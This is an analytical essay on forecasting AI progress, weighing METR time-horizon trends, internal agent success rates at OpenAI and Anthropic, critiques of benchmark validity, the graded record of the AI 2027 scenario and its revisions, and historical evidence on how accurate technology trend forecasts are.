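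These results don't contradict METR's finding that research has sped up, because agents at Anthropic work with people who can supply the judgment. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now use AI to try far more ideas. A company can gain a lot from this even if its agents are bad at choosing ideas.

They do count against a tenfold speed-up. If the mix of work stays the same, a researcher can become ten times faster only if the parts that AI doesn't help with previously took up less than a tenth of their time. That condition seems hard to meet if people still have to choose the questions, notice dead ends and check for inflated results. Running more experiments might partly replace choosing carefully, but only while there is enough compute to run them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that no one outside the companies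 knows how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising a known score, which agents do well.

### What the next year's horizons could show

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. On her view, the doubling time of horizons should fall well below 3.6 months during 2027 and keep falling. If judgment and compute remain bottlenecks, the doubling time should stay near its present level, or lengthen as growth in compute slows. The table shows how the horizon would grow on each path from the 27 hours reported in November 2026.

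| Path | Longest horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | about 90 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | about 270 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | about 380 hours |
| Doubling time halves immediately to 1.8 months | about 2,700 hours |

A year of results should be enough to distinguish the first path from the last, but probably not steady growth from a mild acceleration. The loop may also take time to affect public models, because training takes months, researchers need time to learn to use a new model well, and companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

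Repeating the research tests would help more. Epoch AI plans to do so, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models on more papers. If agents began to match human inventions they had never seen, the main evidence for a judgment bottleneck would be gone. If they still failed in late 2027 while horizons on checkable tasks reached hundreds of hours, the feedback loop would look much more dependent on people than Cotra's extrapolation assumes.

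Companies could also publish more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how it splits its R&D spending between staff and computing. If AI is replacing research labour, computing should take a growing share. That share can't grow indefinitely, because agents use compute that could otherwise run experiments. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's figures that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use each used at least $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the cost becomes unaffordable.

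## Does progress on tests carry over to ordinary work?

Agents generally do worse on ordinary work than on the test tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. If their horizons on ordinary work are shorter by a fixed factor, the same trend applies with a delay. Horizons that are ten times shorter, for example, are 3.3 doublings behind, which is about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. If agents are also improving more slowly on ordinary work, the gap will widen, and a forecast based on tests will be further off every year.

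### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

In a typical METR task, the agent gets written instructions and the files it needs, nobody else changes those files while it works, and a program checks whether it has passed. By contrast, an employee told to fix a slow report may first have to find out which report, who uses it and how fast it needs to be. A colleague may change the database before the job is done. The result may pass every automatic check and still be useless to the people who wanted it.

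Some of these differences make tests easier for AI in particular. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* predicted that all benchmarks would be easier than real tasks in the same field. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI in general seem to improve faster than it does. METR did not know how large the gap was, or whether it affected the rate of improvement as well as the level of performance.

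### Messier tasks and stricter reviewers

To measure how messy their tasks were, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of real work in the original time-horizon study that might make a task harder for AI, such as a limited resource that the agent could waste or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The longer tasks had about three of these features on average, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

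In METR's tests, agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on both, with no plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that agents reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve about as fast, at least within the range of messiness tested. Much ordinary work is messier than anything in that range.

Human reviewers are also stricter than automatic tests. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use without changes. The code often lacked adequate tests and documentation, or was poorly written. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked people who maintain such projects to review AI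 solutions to problems from a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

A rejection rate like that can't be turned into a fixed delay. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent with a two-hour horizon, which passes the tests on half of two-hour tasks, would produce acceptable code on only a quarter of them. At any task length, it would need a perfect test score to reach 50%. The practical loss is smaller than this implies, since a person can sometimes fix a rejected solution in minutes. It also shrinks if newer models write cleaner code.

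### Other kinds of work

METR's 2025 comparison used nine benchmarks, most of them outside its own suite. For benchmarks with only overall scores available, METR assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its software tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce each score. These estimates are rough, but they give some idea of whether software is unusual.

In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. That lag is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at one doubling every four months. Poor tools may have caused part of the gap. One screen-based benchmark's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined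 to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It was the only case in the comparison that METR measured outside a benchmark, so the similar growth rates elsewhere may partly reflect what benchmarks have in common. But one case can't show that real-world progress is generally slow, and driving has little in common with office work.

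For some work, task length hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed, so a time horizon means little. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. METR also notes that these benchmarks mostly don't test the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

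### Tasks that need judgment

The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues included work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers judged the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are improving at this work too. METR described the test designs models produced a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can clear that bar and still be useless to METR. Two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

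Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at hard-to-check tasks and still be improving quickly at them, a distinction missed by people who think it is improving only at checkable ones. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. He thinks the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

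METR's grades support Todd's view that agents are improving, but they provide little evidence of how fast. A planner whose work depends on judgment therefore has good reason to expect better agents, but no measured rate for estimating when they will arrive.

### What OpenAI's staff hand to agents

The most useful workplace data come from OpenAI, whose researchers give agents real work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of delegated two- to four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's staff use the newest models on software and machine learning, where agents are strongest, so success rates are probably lower in most other workplaces.

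The averages also hide large differences between jobs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 75% failure rate on complex inference code, which runs a trained model for its users. Agents therefore succeeded about three times as often at monitoring a training run as at writing this code. A company deciding what to delegate would learn more from these two figures than from the overall average.

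OpenAI did not time people on these tasks or write a separate test for each one. An earlier *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026), published in September, describes the method used for data up to July. An AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome, and OpenAI defined a task's length as the estimated time a person would have needed. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report used the same method and a fifth of the tasks were uncertain, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% (if all the uncertain tasks failed) to 57% (if they all succeeded).

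In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. A company that counted assisted successes along with unaided ones would get a much higher success rate than one that counted only unaided work, but it would learn less about how much staff time the agents saved.

The rise from 23% to 46% may also partly reflect changes in what staff delegated. Suppose staff delegate only monitoring and inference-code tasks, and agents succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved at either. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January.

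Other changes would lower the success rate. As staff come to trust agents, they may hand over vaguer and harder work they used to keep. OpenAI says that high-level and longer tasks have become more common. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult. It is hard to say which bias is larger. A company could avoid the problem by giving each new model the same sample of its past jobs.

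Staff at OpenAI still complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". People OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude models lead. By the company's count, that share rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

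### Naam's case against the horizon charts

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from real work contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He used the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models to estimate their horizons on METR's chart, then compared these estimates with the horizons seen inside each company. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

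Naam finds an even larger gap when he uses the best model from any developer. He estimates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He blames the tests, which favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them.

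Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

The objection to the ECI has some merit. METR's longest horizon on its new tasks in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If that model's success curve had a slope of 0.57, roughly the slope of GPT-5's curve on METR's tests, its 80% horizon would be about five hours. That is far below Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours and would reduce the largest OpenAI gap from 133-fold to about 25-fold. If the conversion from ECI scores inflated his estimates for OpenAI's own models by the same factor, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about six-fold.

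Any lead Anthropic has can't explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam compared each company's internal results with that company's own models. It could help explain why the gap quadruples when he uses the best model from any developer instead. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released data as detailed or as good as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

Impossible tasks could shorten an agent's measured horizon more than their share of the work suggests. An agent may fail because it lacks access to a system or because the request can't be met. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.57, that makes its 80% horizon about 5.4 times shorter. If 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however good it is, because it would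 have to complete every possible task. A business would still want to know about these failures, but they are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

Errors in the estimated task lengths would also lower the 80% horizon. If the classifier records a two-hour job as a ten-minute one and the agent fails it, the agent looks unreliable on short tasks. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, and that such errors generally lower 80% horizons. OpenAI's estimates for work that nobody timed are unlikely to be much more accurate.

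These objections weaken Naam's exact ratios more than his general point. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself says its models do worse on work assigned by OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks. The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured, especially at an 80% success rate.

### Has ordinary work fallen further behind?

OpenAI's success rates can be turned into a rough doubling time with METR's formula. A 23% success rate is 0.30 successes for every failure, and 46% is 0.85, so the odds of success rose 2.85-fold. The natural logarithm of 2.85 is 1.05. Each doubling of the horizon adds β, the slope of the curve, to the logarithm of the odds. With a β of 0.57:

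1.05 / 0.57 ≈ 1.84 doublings in seven months, or one every 3.8 months

The same calculation for tasks of four to eight hours gives 2.25 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. Both doubling times are close to the 3.6 months that METR found on its tests. On this evidence, agents' performance on ordinary research work at OpenAI lags their performance on the tests but is improving about as fast.

This result depends on a slope, β, taken from METR's tests. If success at OpenAI falls less steeply as tasks get longer, the same rise in success means more doublings. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the slope. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so the difference in log-odds between the groups estimates β. It was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, and the average is close to METR's value.

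If the slope did change that much, how fast the length of tasks agents can handle grows depends on the success rate a planner needs. The table shows the curves that pass through OpenAI's two figures for each month. These curves treat 2.8 and 5.7 hours as roughly typical task lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
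| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% horizon was also close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. He used OpenAI's data too, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but it shows how he could find slow growth in the same workplace where success on long tasks doubled. Agents learned to complete many more long tasks while still failing a fair share of short ones. A fixed share of impossible tasks would produce the same pattern.

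The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so small changes in the data can move them a lot. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes instead of 16, and growth in the 80% horizon would no longer look slow. The 50% horizon would barely change. Naam's finding of slow growth also covers only June to October, a short period for a trend. The evidence that agents are improving quickly on long research tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their reliability has stalled.

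A company can plan around the faster trend if it can easily recognise and discard failed work. A company that needs an agent to be right 80% of the time should not assume that the 80% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon.

The gap in level is also uncertain. The 2.2-hour horizon in October was about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, which puts the horizon on OpenAI's work 3.6 doublings, or 13 months, behind the one on the tests. But the two figures may be based on people with different knowledge of the code. METR times newcomers to a project, who in its small check took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows its code, a 2.2-hour task might take one of METR's contractors 11 to 40 hours. Much or even all of the gap could then come from whose time is measured.

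### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as design, video and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The test therefore avoids automatic scoring, which is one of the main reasons to distrust the time horizon.

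In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. If a planner had concluded in 2025 that agents could do almost no freelance work, that conclusion would have been badly out of date a year later.

We can also convert these scores into a doubling time, but the result deserves little weight because nobody knows how steeply success on these projects falls with their length. With the borrowed slope of 0.57, the rise to 41.3% is 5.8 doublings in just over a year, or about one every two months. Using the 21% scores instead gives one every three months. Both rates are also doubtful because an agent that learns to handle one kind of video file may start to pass a whole group of projects at once, however long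 they are.

The index is still strong evidence that progress isn't confined to work that a program can score. It is weaker evidence about jobs inside a company, because each project comes with a brief and the necessary files. The agent doesn't have to work out what the client wants over several meetings, or deal with the consequences of its early decisions for months. The best agent still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

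## How accurate have forecasts from trends like this been?

Several forecasters have predicted how long a task agents could handle by a given date, and some of those dates have passed. METR's results allow only a rough check of these forecasts. METR notes that its error bars have usually covered about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models that pass most of its tasks. A forecast of 24 hours is therefore consistent with a measurement of 40 hours, and a forecast is clearly wrong only if the gap is much larger.

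### Forecasts of the time horizon

At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments that progress would be very fast that year. He thought models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got larger training runs to work well, though he treated this as a real possibility, not a firm prediction. The longest horizon METR had measured by August was GPT-5's, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months later than he had suggested.

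After GPT-5 came out, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He also expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks of work (80 hours) around the start of 2028. That rate gives a horizon of 15.5 hours for November 2026 when starting from GPT-5's original 137 minutes, or 24 hours when starting from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours.

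His forecast has held up so far, even though METR now estimates the doubling time at about 110 days. Over 15 months, the two rates give horizons that differ by only a factor of 2.8, and measurement error can hide much of that difference. It should be obvious by the start of 2028, because a 110-day doubling time would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 350 hours.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that agents would have a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40. Growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have produced a little under 20 hours, and she went slightly higher because recent growth might have been faster. Then METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress, and raised her guess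 to over 100 hours.

The November figure of 27 hours is very close to her first forecast and about a quarter of her second. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 35 hours in the remaining six weeks of the year.

METR made the new tasks harder, which might explain part of the miss. When METR (2026) changed its suite in January, some estimates moved by about a factor of two. Explaining the whole miss in Cotra's March forecast would take a factor of about three. Errors in the human times, which ErnestScribbler examined, could explain the rest. The evidence favours her January forecast, but not conclusively. She had also warned in March that METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the best models by December.

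If the March forecast was too high, the error probably came from its starting point. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December means doubling about every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate METR later estimated. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. The same growth from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, would reach 44 hours in December, much nearer to what METR found. When forecasters extrapolate from the newest model, any error in that one measurement carries into every later forecast.

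### One-year forecasts of tests and revenue

Forecasts of test scores have also been fairly accurate over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
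|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

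Among the tests, forecasters missed by the most on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from the few dozen explanations forecasters gave that one reason was that they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Instead, they argued that the test would be hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

Revenue was almost double the median forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many people expected would have produced at most $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. These forecasters greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, even though they were more optimistic about it than most people.

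People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in the survey as those who expected them later. One-year accuracy therefore does little to help a planner choose between forecasters who disagree about the next ten years.

### AI 2027's first year

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many dated predictions about tests, money and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year after its start would take about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

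The overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. They first averaged within categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace. AI's contribution to research was behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

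Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their forecast of METR's 80% time horizon in two ways. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which was drawn incorrectly. Critics who compare METR's results with that graph are therefore partly measuring the drawing error. But readers in 2025 had only the graph to plan from, and forecasters can match the results more easily if they choose between two curves once the results are known.

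Both scores also apply only to tests. Naam calculates that, for real work at 80% success, the original scenario's horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Those ratios share the problems of his other comparisons, such as including tasks that no agent could have completed, but a forecast can clearly be close on METR's tasks and far too high for office work.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

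The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times this year. Its dates refer to three different milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
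- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast from | Milestone | Median or forecast | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | (starting point) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizons; Opus 4.6 |
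| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding; AI revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors: probably during 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November forecast is a bigger change than the dates alone suggest, because it puts a harder milestone at about the time the most optimistic author had expected an easier one. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in The Guardian, The Independent and Inc that it says made substantial errors in reporting such changes.

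In April, most of the change came from the time horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's larger suite and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

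That last step was a judgment that could not be tested against METR's data. At one doubling every four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by more than six months. Even with the lower requirement, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about an hour would have needed about 11 doublings to reach a year of work (2,000 hours), which would have taken until late 2029. His median was mid-2028, so he must have expected something beyond steady doubling, such as doubling times that keep getting shorter.

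By August the group wanted a better measure than time horizons, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two reasons. First, no one knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Second, people disagree strongly about how much the growth of horizons will accelerate, and their answers lead to vastly different dates.

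They preferred to forecast coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. His overall median, from a fuller model that combined several methods, was six months earlier.

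This measure has a less uncertain end point. The group's full model used a U of 32 instead of 20, which would add only three and a half months to the forecast. The measure's weakness is its starting point. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and those estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If today's uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the same formula would put the Automated Coder almost a year later.

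The group also used revenue as a third measure, and all three measures gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues called this a "somewhat encouraging sign" but remained very uncertain. Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Their medians were about two years apart, so planners who read only the medians would miss most of the disagreement.

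Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

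They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff put it in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

The last method deserves caution because a model that gives an observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and the few runs that match the observation are then a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for the cause of its error but reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate of the speed-up also had a wide range. The forecasters were right to respond to a large surprise, but the size of their response depends heavily on one report that outsiders cannot fully check.

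The August forecasts also assume that developers move as fast as the technology allows, and the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. A new law that slowed development could make these dates wrong even if the forecasts were right about the technology.

According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined this partly as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, but the research agents tested in 2026 still chose and judged ideas poorly. The forecast has a few months left, and people may well disagree about whether it came true, because performance across "most disciplines" is much harder to test than a time horizon measured in hours.

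### Why a short record makes long forecasts poor

One or two years of AI forecasts can't show how far ahead a trend is worth extending, so planners need longer records from many technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and tested forecasts on the 53 that had clearly improved.

They modelled progress as a random walk with drift:

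yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is that year's random shock. In a random walk, shocks have lasting effects. If the cost falls less than expected one year, the next year starts from that higher cost, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start at the latest value and add τ times the average change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and the estimate of the drift may be wrong. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is roughly:

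K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the new shocks. Good and bad years partly cancel, so this term grows only in proportion to time. The second term, τ²/m, comes from the estimated drift. If the estimate is too high, it is too high by the same amount in every future year, so the errors add up, and forecasting twice as far ahead quadruples this part of the variance. A longer record reduces the second term because a lucky or unlucky run of years has less effect on a long average.

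The table shows the value of τ + τ²/m for three lengths of record.

| Years ahead | 3 years of data | 8 years of data | 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 22.5 | 13.3 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is more than three times as large with three years of data as with 30. When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, half the variance comes from not knowing the underlying rate.

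Testing more models each year doesn't solve this, because the record gets longer only as time passes. With monthly data, m and τ are both 12 times larger and the variance of each shock is 12 times smaller, so the result is the same.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on the previous five yearly changes. Forecast errors grew with how far ahead they looked, much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so they cancelled out less than they would by chance. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors matched well. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer range progress was slightly slower than forecast.

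We can apply the formula to time horizons, but only as an illustration. Yearly growth has ranged from about 3.3-fold to tenfold, which suggests a K of around 0.5 in natural logarithms. The forecast depends on which part of the record we use. Time horizons grew about fourfold a year on average from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026, while the recent doubling time of 3.6 months gives tenfold growth a year.

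| Record used | Growth per year | Forecast for late 2028 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (about 8 years) | 4× | 440 hours | 90 to 2,100 hours |
| Recent trend (about 3 years) | 10× | 2,700 hours | 440 to 17,000 hours |

These ranges are probably still too narrow. Doubling the variance, as the historical tests suggest, would widen the second range to about 200 to 36,000 hours. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and horizons have grown faster than any technology in their data. Their full formula includes a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) because K is an estimate, and that factor is infinite with three years of data.

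In their tests, longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could check. That favours the slower rate, unless the growth of task horizons changed around 2024, which would make the early years misleading. The evidence for a change is fairly good, so a planner should take the faster rate seriously, but eight years of data can't rule out a return to the slower one.

Two features of the study make trends look more reliable than they may be for AI. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had not clearly improved over the whole record. A forecaster early in a trend can't make that selection, because they don't know which technologies will keep improving. Farmer and Lafond also studied costs, which people can measure much more precisely than horizons. Some of the jumps in METR's chart are measurement errors that don't carry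 over to the next model, so starting a forecast from a line fitted through several models is safer than starting from the latest point, as Cotra's March forecast suggests.

Using another measure of progress may not make a forecast much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. The AI Futures Project's three methods could also share errors, so their agreement is weak reassurance, especially as the same few people chose the inputs.

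### Solar power and processor speeds

Planners have made large mistakes both by ignoring steady trends and by relying on them. Solar power is the best-known case of ignoring a trend. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected about 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity actually grew around 40% a year from 2009 to 2016.

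Later outlooks repeated the error. The agency raised its starting point each time but generally assumed that the amount installed each year would stay roughly level. It describes its projections as scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts. Solar panels were already clearly getting cheaper, and Farmer and Lafond report that prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Extending that trend would have given a strong reason to doubt that annual installations would level off, though it would not have predicted them directly.

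Expert judgment has also erred in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. They recommend using trend forecasts alongside expert opinion, partly because forecasters can measure how accurate the trend forecasts have been.

Even a trend with a much longer record than AI's can fall short of forecasts, as processor clock speeds did. Clock speed, the number of basic cycles a chip completes each second, rose about a hundredfold in ordinary desktop computers between 1990 and the early 2000s. Intel launched its Pentium 4 in 2000 at up to 1.5 gigahertz and expected the design to reach about 10 gigahertz eventually, but it reached only 3.8 gigahertz. In 2004, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version and turned to chips with several processing cores.

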